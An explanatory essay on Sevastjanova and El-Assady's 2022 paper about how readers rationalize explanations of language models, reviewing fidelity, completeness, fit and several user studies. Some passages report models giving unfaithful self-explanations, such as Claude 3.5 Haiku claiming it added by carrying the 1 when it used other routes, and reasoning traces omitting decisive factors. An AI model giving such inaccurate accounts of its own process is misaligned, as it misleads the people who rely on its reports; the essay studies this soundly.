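# The rationalization trap: Sevastjanova and El-Assady on explaining language models

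## The 2022 paper, its authors and the explanations it addressed

Language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text to represent and produce language. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops and tests ways to show people why AI systems behave as they do, such as a heatmap over the words of a sentence or a written reason. In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Rita Sevastjanova and Mennatallah El-Assady (2022) argue that explanations of language models are unusually easy to misread. People understand language by intuition, whereas the models learn patterns in text. When an explanation is wrong, partial or unwelcome, readers tend to fill the gaps with their own sense of how language works and so form false beliefs about the model.

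Sevastjanova and El-Assady wrote this short position paper for the first Workshop on Communication in Human-AI Interaction and posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 14 July 2022. The workshop took place ten days later at IJCAI-ECAI 2022, a large international AI conference. Renoux (2022), in *CHAI@IJCAI-ECAI 2022*, reports eight paper presentations and a program for people from AI, human-computer interaction and cognitive science. Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue through a thought experiment. They work through what can happen when someone reads an explanation, draw the outcomes as a decision tree, and conclude that a good explanation must be accurate, complete and fitted to its reader. They cite other people's experiments but ran none themselves, and they end by promising user studies to measure the effects of rationalization.

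### Two visualization researchers and a question about grammar

Both authors build visual tools for studying text and earned their doctorates at the University of Konstanz in Germany. Sevastjanova, who was still there in 2022, is now a postdoc at ETH Zurich and works on the vectors of numbers that language models use to represent words. In her published dissertation, *Interactive Visual Investigation of Word Embedding Contextualizations in Large Language Models* (2025), she complains that researchers usually study these vectors through big tasks such as question answering and overlook finer matters, such as how a model represents function words.

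El-Assady heads ETH's Interactive Visualization and Intelligence Augmentation lab. Her main interest, according to a profile from ELLIIT, a Swedish research network, is interfaces through which people and AI systems solve problems together. In *Levels of Explainability for Human-AI Interaction in Visual Text Analytics*, El-Assady (2023) divided the users of one kind of text-analysis software into four groups, from machine learning experts to people who know only the subject matter, and built a different tool for each. The UN's *Panel Members* list includes her among the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Lennon and Mohamed (2026), in *Putting humans at the centre*, quote her on the need to understand the "co-adaptation loop", in which people and AI systems each change as new information arrives. The 2022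 paper includes a version of this idea, that a good explanation may have to change the reader's picture of language.

An earlier study helps explain why two visualization researchers would worry about grammar. In 2021, Sevastjanova and El-Assady published *Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics* with Kalouli and two other colleagues. They examined BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns each word of a sentence into a vector and recomputes that vector in each of 12 layers, taking the surrounding words into account, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. The team wanted to know how much these vectors differ, and for which words.

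They used a measure called self-similarity, from earlier work by Kawin Ethayarajh. For a given word and layer, it is the average cosine similarity between the word's vectors from every sentence in which it occurs. A value near 1 means that the word has almost the same vector in every sentence, and a low value means that the vector changes a lot with context. The team computed self-similarity for 496 words in 800 sentences, mostly from news text, and built a visual tool, LMExplorer, to display all 12 layers at once.

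Linguists distinguish content words, which carry the subject matter ("river", "attorney"), from function words, which do grammatical work ("the", "of"), and place them at opposite ends of a scale. BERT's vectors matched linguistic theory at both ends. "Tsunami", which has a single meaning, kept a stable vector, while the vectors for "set", which has many unrelated meanings, and for "of" and "the" changed with context. Modal verbs (must, should), quantifiers (some, every) and temporal adverbials (yesterday, now) fall in the middle of the scale. Because these words occur in all sorts of contexts, the team expected their vectors to change heavily with context, but the scores were middling. The team concluded that BERT represents modals and quantifiers much like simple words with one meaning.

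They use "fails" to mean that the model doesn't match what linguistic theory predicts, not that it gives wrong answers on a task. The team also devised some of its criteria to explain patterns it had already seen, coded its expectations only as high or low, and warned that the scores depend on word frequency and could differ in another corpus. BERT is a small, old model by 2026 standards. The result is still directly relevant to the later argument, because fluent readers understand words like "should" and "some" without thinking, and if a model represents those words differently, the readers' fluency is a poor guide to what the model does with them.

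### What explaining a language model meant in 2022

Most of the explanations that the 2022 paper discusses are for models like BERT, used as classifiers. Developers first train such a model on a large body of text, like Wikipedia articles, then add an output layer and train it further on labeled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. People usually want to know why the model gave a review a particular label.

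Sevastjanova and El-Assady describe the standard ways of classifying explanations. An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's whole prediction process. Self-explaining methods produce the explanation directly from the prediction process, while post-hoc methods derive it afterwards. Some methods use only the data, and others take the model's behavior into account. Explanations can also be reached by testing a hypothesis about the model, generalizing from observed patterns, or drawing contrasts.

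The most disputed of these distinctions is between built-in and after-the-fact explanation. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes two camps, one of which holds that only models designed to be explainable can be explained. The worry about after-the-fact methods is that they can produce explanations that are convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

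The most popular post-hoc method was feature attribution, also called saliency, which scores each input word by how much it contributed to the output. Madsen (2024) gives the example of a two-sentence review, "The movie was great. I really liked it.", which a model rates as 94% positive. One method, LIME, repeatedly deletes random words, records how the 94% changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results, in which each word's weight is its score. Integrated gradients, another common method, moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. Its scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the two inputs, so if the model rated the blank input 50% positive, the scores for the review would add up to 0.44.

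Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap. Here, "great" and "liked" might be strongly colored and "the" nearly white. The colors don't show why "great" has its weight or whether "really" counted by itself or only together with "liked". Anyone who knows English will fill in both answers without noticing.

Sevastjanova and El-Assady cite a 2021 survey to show how popular feature attribution is. In it, Hua Shen and Ting-Hao Huang tagged more than 200 papers on explaining language-processing models. Around 44% of the papers used feature attribution, and under 1% used counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would have changed the output (replacing "great" with "dull" may flip the label, for example). These figures reflect what researchers were building more than what the public was seeing. The imbalance bothers Sevastjanova and El-Assady because Tim Miller reported in a 2019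 review of social-science research that people mostly ask why one thing happened rather than another, and care more about causes than probabilities. The word scores that feature attribution produces don't help much with contrasts or causes.

Since then, written explanations have become common. Chatbots will give a reason for almost any answer on request, and developers now train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before the final answer, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes. A reason that a model writes for its own answer is called a self-explanation, but it is not necessarily "self-explaining" in the older sense, because the text may not reflect the process that produced the answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that asking a model for its reasons only runs the model again and produces an output like any other.

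### Mental models of language

A mental model is a person's internal picture of some part of the world, used to reason and to take in new information. Sevastjanova and El-Assady give the example of a car, which a mechanic pictures differently from a passenger. Everyone who uses language also has a mental model of it, shaped by experience, education and profession. This model changes over time, as when children learn grammar at school or adults learn a second language by comparing it with their first. According to Sevastjanova and El-Assady, most people overestimate how well they understand language. They believe they understand all of a text, but they grasp its meaning much better than its structure or the grammatical function of its words.

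Sevastjanova and El-Assady distinguish between specialists with computational training, who think of language partly in terms of the algorithms they use to process text, and those with theoretical training, who think of it in terms of the linguistic theory they studied. The two groups may disagree, for example, about the importance of stopwords, very common words such as "the", "of" and "and". The 2022 paper does not elaborate on this disagreement, but the 2021 study does. Programmers have mostly treated function words as stopwords and often delete them before an analysis begins, whereas theoretical linguists hold that some of these words have content of their own and that all of them have a place on the scale. If both see a heatmap with a high score on "of", the programmer may suspect a bug and the linguist may attribute the score to grammar, and either could be wrong about the model.

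This contrast says little about the people who read explanations. The authors list five groups that need them: developers, business owners, decision-makers, the people whom the decisions affect, and regulators. Few people outside the first group have any training in linguistics, and the authors say little about what a regulator's mental model of language contains. They also use the term loosely. When they describe an explanation that matches a reader's expectations, those expectations may be about "language models and/or language", though a grammarian can understand English very well without knowing anything about BERT.

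### Four uses of "rationalization"

"Rationalization", the word in the paper's title, has several meanings in related fields. They are easy to confuse because they all involve coming up with reasons after the fact.

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2019) describes how people rationalize their own conduct. They act first, then invent the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and often end up holding them. Cushman thinks this may be useful because it passes information between the different mental processes that guide behavior.

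"AI rationalization" is an engineering technique. In *Rationalization* (2017), Upol Ehsan and colleagues train a network to describe a software agent's actions in the words a human would most likely use in the agent's place, whether or not those words match how the agent decided. Despite the title of their paper, Sevastjanova and El-Assady recommend this technique.

Researchers in language processing also apply the term more widely, to any written reason that a model produces after its prediction. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses it this way but calls it a misnomer, since a rationalization in the dictionary sense can be false. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) gives the example of a model that might justify its label for an animal with "because it has whiskers", "because it has stripes" or "because it eats meat". Each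 reason sounds reasonable to a person, whichever features the model used. Newer models' chains of thought raise the same difficulty. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that they can read like valid derivations and still omit factors that decided the answer.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* doesn't treat this as a defect. It says that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make sense of the answer, not a trace of the model's internal activity. That seems right for a person who is checking the answer, but such reasons don't help someone who wants to know how the model will behave next time. The 2022 paper is about this second case, where the beliefs are about the model.

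In the paper, rationalization is something the reader does. Sevastjanova and El-Assady define it as an attempt to find reasons for behavior or decisions, and credit the definition to a 2018 essay by Vincent Vanhoucke, "Interpretability and post-rationalization". Taken alone, the definition would cover all the other uses of the word, and true reasons as well as false ones. The context narrows it to a person who has an explanation that is fragmentary or doesn't fit expectations, and who starts to invent reasons for what the model did. They often add "harmful" or "untruthful" to the word, which suggests that a lucky guess would count as rationalization too. Someone who looks at the film-review heatmap and decides that the model weighted "great" because it is a word of praise may well be right, but the colors alone don't show whether that was the reason.

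## The argument: three conditions and the ways an explanation can fail

### The premises

Sevastjanova and El-Assady begin their argument by comparing understanding language to driving a car, since people do both out of habit and without conscious effort. The patterns that language models learn often don't match people's intuitive understanding of language, and explanations of the models are frequently unfaithful or partial, which leaves gaps for readers to fill.

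The claim about filling gaps has support from psychology. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi and colleagues describe a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car drove at 50, and a hidden bump threw it off the road. Someone who hears only about the misread sign may conclude that the software is bad at reading signs. Jacovi and colleagues compared many explanation methods with this kind of full causal story and found that each left out at least one part. They warn that people tend to supply the missing part by imagining what they would have done in the machine's place.

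The claim about how models process text is shakier. Sevastjanova and El-Assady call the processing "sequential", but they later describe self-attention, the mechanism inside BERT, as using the words on both sides of a word. They also write that models learn "the form and not the meaning" of language, a much bigger claim that they take from another paper.

### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Formally, it is a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A model trained only to predict text is given many e's but no i's, and more text only adds e's, so Bender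 and Koller conclude that the model has no way to learn M.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns to predict their replies well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

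*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) collects three replies. Piantadosi and Hill hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which text can teach. People learn what a prime number is without seeing one, for example. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that uses the name, and a model trained on that community's writing may refer to him in the same way. Pavlick thinks researchers should settle the question by examining what models represent. In a 2022 survey, about half of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), the representations in these models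 are meaningless if meaning is only reference, but arguably not if it also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense.

Researchers have since made some progress on Pavlick's proposal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They broke its internal activity into "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept, and asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used largely the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, plus separate features for the language of the answer. When the team replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language.

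This counts against the view that models learn only which words go together within a language. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who require a link to something outside language and had already granted that neural networks capture similarity of meaning. The method gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it works through a simplified replacement for the model.

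The abilities of current models don't settle the dispute either. Bender and Koller thought it absurd to expect a text-only model to execute a Java program or count the jumping dogs in a photograph. Chatbots in 2026 can do both, but their developers also train them on images, human ratings and the results of running code. Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than form from their argument. That exemption arguably covers the classifiers Sevastjanova and El-Assady had in mind, since these learn from examples that people have labeled.

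The argument about explanations, however, depends only on the claim that models often work differently from how people expect, not on the strong claim. Readers go wrong whenever a model computes something other than what they suppose, whether or not it also grasps meaning. Two people who both understand English can judge a review by different methods, and each will misread the other if they assume the methods are the same. Sevastjanova and El-Assady's 2021 finding that BERT represents words like "should" much like simple words with one meaning is evidence of such a difference between models and people's expectations, but it doesn't show whether BERT understands those words.

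### The decision tree, with one film review

Sevastjanova and El-Assady set three conditions for a successful explanation:

- Fidelity: it truthfully represents the model's behavior.
- Completeness: it covers all the model's properties, because missing information distorts the truth.
- Fit: it either matches the reader's mental model or succeeds in calibrating it, which means moving it towards how the language model really behaves.

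Their decision tree follows an explanation through these conditions to one of three outcomes, which are truthful understanding, rationalization and no understanding.

An invented example can illustrate every path. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The film was not bad" negative because "bad" affects its score and "not" has no effect. A faithful heatmap colors "bad" strongly and leaves "not" white. Suppose the heatmap also comes with a note that deleting "not" leaves the score unchanged. Assume that nothing else about the model matters here, so the explanation is complete.

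A programmer who has built simple word-counting classifiers expects this and understands the label without changing their mental model (path A). A film critic expects "not bad" to count as mild praise and is surprised, but accepts the explanation and learns that this classifier treats the two words separately (path B). The authors also put newcomers on path B if they have no expectations about language models and are willing to accept what they see.

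A second critic sees the same heatmap but doesn't believe it, and decides that the classifier must have detected a grudging tone, since people who really like a film don't call it "not bad". This is path C, where a reader rationalizes even though the explanation is true and complete. Sevastjanova and El-Assady suggest that distrust of the model or the explanation may be one cause.

Now suppose the software draws an unfaithful heatmap, with "film" in the strongest color. One reader trusts it and concludes that people who write "film" instead of "movie" are harsher reviewers, and that the classifier has learned this. The reader has changed their mental model to suit a false explanation (path D). Sevastjanova and El-Assady call this outcome dangerous, and cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which even random heatmaps raised people's trust in a model's predictions. Another reader finds the idea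 absurd and ignores the heatmap. This reader avoids a false belief but learns nothing about the classifier, and may be less willing to trust the next heatmap.

The tree treats doubt unevenly. The second critic and the skeptic both reject what they see, but Sevastjanova and El-Assady assign rationalization to the critic and the milder outcome, no understanding, to the skeptic. A reader could surely reject a faithful heatmap without inventing another explanation. Neither reader can tell from the colors whether the heatmap is faithful, so the advice to be skeptical protects some readers and misleads others.

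A partial explanation can affect readers in different ways. If the software shows the faithful heatmap without the note about deleting "not", one reader may learn only that "bad" mattered, which is partial understanding. Another may learn nothing from it and come to no harm. A third may decide that the classifier read "not bad" as a phrase and that the heatmap happened to color only its last word. Sevastjanova and El-Assady think most real explanations are partial, because they usually show the result of one method applied to one phenomenon. They also expect the outcome to be uncertain when nobody knows whether an explanation is faithful.

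### A false explanation that the reader already believes

Suppose finally that the unfaithful heatmap puts the strongest color on "not". The heatmap looks right to anyone who knows English, because "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence. The reader concludes that the classifier took the negation into account and only got wrong how much praise "not bad" expresses, when in fact the classifier did not use "not" at all.

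The 2022 paper names no path for this reader in its text or figure captions. On path D, the reader changes their mental model to suit a false explanation, and on the skeptic's path the reader doubts the explanation. This reader does neither. One could stretch path D to fit, because the reader acquires a false belief about this classifier while their picture of English stays the same, and Sevastjanova and El-Assady use "mental model" loosely enough to cover both. But an explanation that clashes with the reader's expectations gives them a reason to check it. This reader could expose the mistake by deleting "not" and seeing that the score doesn't change, but has no reason to try.

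This seems to me the worst gap in the tree, and it isn't hypothetical.

Lindsey and colleagues found a real case when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel routes. One estimates that the answer is near 92. Another finds only the last digit, using a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they yield 95. When the team asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

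Children learn that method at school, so most readers would accept the explanation at once. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another, by imitating the explanations in its training text. They didn't test how readers judged the explanation, and it is a single example from one model. But it shows that a self-explanation can be false about the process and still match both the right answer and the reader's expectations.

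### Two senses of fidelity

The addition example also shows that the fidelity condition is ambiguous. Sevastjanova and El-Assady ask that explanations truthfully represent the model, but they take their definition from *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), where fidelity is how closely a simpler model imitates the original's outputs. By that measure, carrying the 1 is a perfect explanation of every sum Claude gets right, even though Claude doesn't add that way.

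LIME, the word-deleting method, uses the imitation sense of fidelity. According to *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), it chooses the simple model g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches the real model f's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained, π defines what counts as close, and Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME therefore gives up some accuracy to produce an explanation that people can read. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) instead defines fidelity as agreement with the mechanisms the model used, so both senses are still in use.

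In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Addition is a counterexample, because a program that carries the 1 and a model that adds by parallel routes can produce the same sums by different methods.

The best reply is that Sevastjanova and El-Assady plainly want the stricter sense, since they later ask designers to base explanations on a model's "inner-workings". Imitation may be enough for someone who only wants to predict ordinary outputs, but it helps less in predicting mistakes, because Claude may not make the same errors as a person who forgets to carry. The stricter sense is harder to check because nobody can directly observe a model's reasoning. Researchers instead use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding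 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

### Fit and the pull of plausibility

Requiring explanations to fit their readers also creates a risk, because the easiest way to match a reader's mental model is to show them what they already believe. The heatmap that stresses "not" does this better than the true one. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They worry that a judge could mistake a convincing but unfaithful explanation for a model's actual reasoning about whether a defendant will reoffend.

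Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because they could trust the model whenever the heatmap looked sensible, even though every heatmap would be false. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

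Sevastjanova and El-Assady answer part of this well. They require fidelity as well as fit, so their conditions don't allow a false explanation that flatters the reader, and a true explanation that contradicts the reader can still succeed by changing the reader's mind. But a designer who can't measure fidelity well, and can easily ask users whether an explanation makes sense, will tend to improve fit. Fit is a safe goal only when someone has also tested the explanation against the model without relying on readers' approval.

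### Completeness, and what a guarantee requires

Completeness is the hardest condition to meet. Sevastjanova and El-Assady concede that complete explanations are difficult and sometimes impossible to produce. Lindsey and colleagues had full access to Claude's internals, but say that their successful cases capture only a small fraction of its mechanisms. Long written reasoning doesn't guarantee completeness either. *State over Tokens* gives the example of a program that writes out the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 on the way to 42. The program needs each number to compute the next, but the list doesn't reveal the rule that produces them.

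Readers may not want completeness, either. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that Sevastjanova and El-Assady cite in its 2019 journal version, reports that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes, and cognitive biases influence the choice. Sevastjanova and El-Assady list this finding among the basic properties of explanations but still demand completeness. They could reply that what people want doesn't necessarily protect them, and that a biased choice of causes is exactly what allows rationalization.

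A more modest standard would require an explanation to be complete only for the question asked. *Explainable AI* (2017) notes, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, that someone who asks why one thing happened rather than another needs only the difference between the two cases. If a reader asks why the classifier called a review negative rather than positive, saying that it counts "bad" and ignores "not" answers the question fully without describing the whole model. But the reader can't tell from that answer what the classifier would do with "hardly bad", and is guessing again if they generalize from it.

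How much this matters depends on what the three conditions are for. In their introduction, Sevastjanova and El-Assady say that only explanations that meet all three can "guarantee" that readers avoid the trap. This is plausible, though partly true by definition, since an explanation that has calibrated the reader's mental model has already produced understanding. In their conclusion, they go further and say that only such explanations will create truthful understanding at all. This contradicts their own account of partial explanations, which allows for partial understanding. Someone who learns only that "bad" weighed heavily knows something true and useful about the classifier.

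*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* offers a standard that partial explanations can meet. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the reader's mental model is coherent, meaning that a reasonable search turns up no behavior that contradicts it. Faithfulness helps, but they don't treat it as necessary. Readers can start with a rough idea and correct it when the AI's behavior surprises them, which is closer to how people usually learn. The standard's weakness is its dependence on what readers check. Someone who tests Claude only on sums it gets right will never find a reason to doubt that it carries the 1.

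## What experiments show about people reading explanations

Sevastjanova and El-Assady cite a 2019 experiment in which Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had people detect deception in text with help from a classifier. Random heatmaps increased people's trust, but the increase can't have come from a better understanding of the classifier, because a random heatmap contains no information about it.

Trust is an indirect measure, though, because people can trust a model without believing anything false about how it works. The 2022 paper also cites two studies with tasks that depend more on understanding. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) measured simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output on new inputs after seeing explanations. Arora and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict a classifier's output and to flip it by changing the input. Someone with a false picture of the classifier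 should struggle with both tasks, at least when that picture leads to different predictions from the true one.

### What readers add to a heatmap

In the closest test of the claim about language intuition, *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff and colleagues (2022) showed heatmaps to lay crowdworkers and asked them to rate how important the words were. Although the colors already gave the answer, the ratings also varied with word length, sentence length, the scores of other words in the sentence and how many heatmaps the person had already seen. The team found similar, though not identical, distortions across several tasks, languages and ways of displaying the scores.

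*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduces several of these effects with Wikipedia text instead of restaurant reviews. One experiment used random scores, and another used SHAP, which scores a word by its average effect when added to different subsets of the other words. In both, people's ratings depended on the word's length, capitalization, and grammatical relation to the rest of its sentence, and on how far they had got through the 150 sentences.

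The grammatical effect is the most relevant here. If two words have the same color and people rate them differently because of their roles in the sentence, the difference comes from the reader's knowledge of language and not from the heatmap. The effects of length and capitals may be purely visual, since a long word takes up more colored space. Misjudging a color is also very different from inventing a reason for what a model did. Because Schuff and colleagues tested only lay people, their results don't show whether linguists and programmers misread heatmaps in different ways, as the 2022 paper suggests.

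### Written explanations and trust

Chatbots explain their answers in sentences, which give readers less to fill in than colors do but may be more persuasive. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems with a chatbot's help. The problems were in the style of the LSAT, an American law school entrance test, and the team chose them so that the chatbot got exactly five right. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw each answer with a short summary of the chatbot's reasoning. A third saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to see the answer.

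The preregistered prediction was that seeing any reasoning would improve people's scores, but it didn't. People who saw summaries of the reasoning solved 6.11 problems on average, and people who saw only answers solved 6.18. The summaries did raise trust, from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale. Both groups used GPT-5, so a difference between models can't explain these results. The finding extends Lai and Tan's result about trust to written explanations.

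People who saw full traces did worse, solving 5.46 problems on average. That group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's full traces aren't available, and only that group had to press a button to see the answers. The lower score could come from the long traces, the button or both. All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, so the people with full traces overestimated themselves the most.

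These are beliefs about the participants' own performance, not about the model. Their comments suggest that many of them hadn't formed any theory of the model. About 35% of the full-trace group used the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, and one person wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Around 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. Someone who copies an answer relies too much on the model but doesn't need to invent a reason for what it did.

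Explanations sometimes help people answer questions correctly. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by about 29% and their confidence by about 25%. The sample is small. Also, a good argument for a correct answer can help people reach it even if the model reached it some other way.

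Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied what happens when people can't check the answer themselves. They showed high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person saw eight problems, four with right answers and four with wrong ones, and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each group had 25 people.

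| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Said it helped them understand how the AI got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and after-the-fact arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. I think their numbers only weakly support this.

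People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones, which would be a benefit if the result holds up. The after-the-fact arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than four percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Palod and colleagues defined "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 42% to 44% for the other groups in the table. They attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation. A fifth group, who read arguments both for and against each answer, accepted the fewest wrong ones.

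The last column matters more for the rationalization trap. The after-the-fact arguments came from a different model, DeepSeek V3, which was given only the problem and R1's answer, with no information about how R1 had reached it, and was instructed to explain why the answer was correct. People still said in 83% of cases that its argument helped them understand how the AI reached the answer, far more often than for R1's own trace. This is close to the case that the 2022 decision tree leaves out, in which a reader accepts an unfaithful explanation because it makes sense. The result shows that people's feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation describes the model. It doesn't show that they prefer a false account to a true one, because R1's traces may not be faithful either.

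Other ratings support this. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people judged summaries and after-the-fact explanations of R1's traces to be more faithful and easier to understand than the traces themselves. A summary can hardly be more faithful than the text it summarizes, so people were probably responding to how well it read. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2026) reports that R1's long traces were the best for training other models but got the lowest ratings for interpretability. That fits the 2022 paper's premise that what works for a language model can differ from what makes sense to a person.

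### Predicting what the model will do

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested the beliefs people form from explanations. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer to it and a related follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. The volunteers predicted once without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then again after seeing it.

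With the explanations, participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about one more correct prediction in every fifty. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth call the gains in accuracy modest and uneven. Explanations helped most when the follow-up question added background facts (accuracy rose from 76% to 82%), and slightly hurt when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up (from 56% to 54%). GPT-4 is an old model now, and 28 people is a small sample. But a large rise in confidence with little gain in accuracy is what we would expect if readers were filling gaps with plausible guesses.

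Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, as a cheap substitute for human readers. On average across explanations from three models, the explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. On questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Developers who test explanations on simulated readers could badly overestimate how much real readers will learn.

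Unusually, the volunteers also had to write down why they made each prediction. Some found a rule in the explanation and applied it correctly. One noticed that GPT-4 had mentioned free and reduced-price school lunches for eligible students, and used this to work out how it would answer a question about whether lunch was guaranteed. Another couldn't tell what GPT-4 would say about a dealer buying a Boeing 737-800, because the explanation depended on conditions that the follow-up question had changed.

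In other cases the explanation led people away from a correct prediction. GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one volunteer concluded that "police officers will be judged dangerous". Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic, because the detail that convinced the reader didn't determine the model's answer. The reader combines part of an explanation with common sense and forms a false expectation about the model, which is very close to what Sevastjanova and El-Assady mean by rationalization. However, Hong and Roth chose these cases as illustrations and don't report how often each kind occurred.

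### Learning from a wrong explanation

On path D of the decision tree, a reader trusts a false explanation and changes their mental model to fit it. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar by asking 160 people, in four groups, to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. After a first test, everyone classified twelve buildings, and three of the groups received advice from GPT-4o. Everyone then classified six more buildings without advice and described each style in their own words.

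The advice was always right. The team had GPT-4o add a correct explanation for one group and a wrong one for another. The wrong explanations pointed to features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style.

| Group | Accuracy with AI advice (if any) | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
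| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Wrong explanations made people less accurate while they were using the AI than correct explanations did, even though the advice was equally good and people could open a correct description of the styles at any time. People who had read wrong explanations also described the styles less well than people who had seen only the advice. Both differences were statistically significant.

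Spitzer and colleagues' test doesn't establish the claim in their abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone afterwards. The gap between 72.5% and 63.3% was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). People with wrong explanations did about as well alone as people who had seen only the advice, and better than people who had never had AI help, so correct advice taught them something despite the explanations.

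The experiment gives some support to path D, because people absorbed false claims from an explanation that came with a correct answer. But the claims were about buildings, and nobody asked participants how GPT-4o had recognized Art Deco.

### SyntaxShap and the negation problem

Two years after their warning, Sevastjanova and El-Assady published a new explanation method with Kenza Amara. *SyntaxShap* (2024) adapts SHAP to explain why a language model predicts a particular next word.

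SHAP builds on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the words of the sentence, and the winnings are the probability the model gives to its predicted next word. A word's score is the average change in that probability when the word is added to many subsets ("coalitions") of the other words. An ordinary Shapley value uses every possible subset, including ungrammatical ones.

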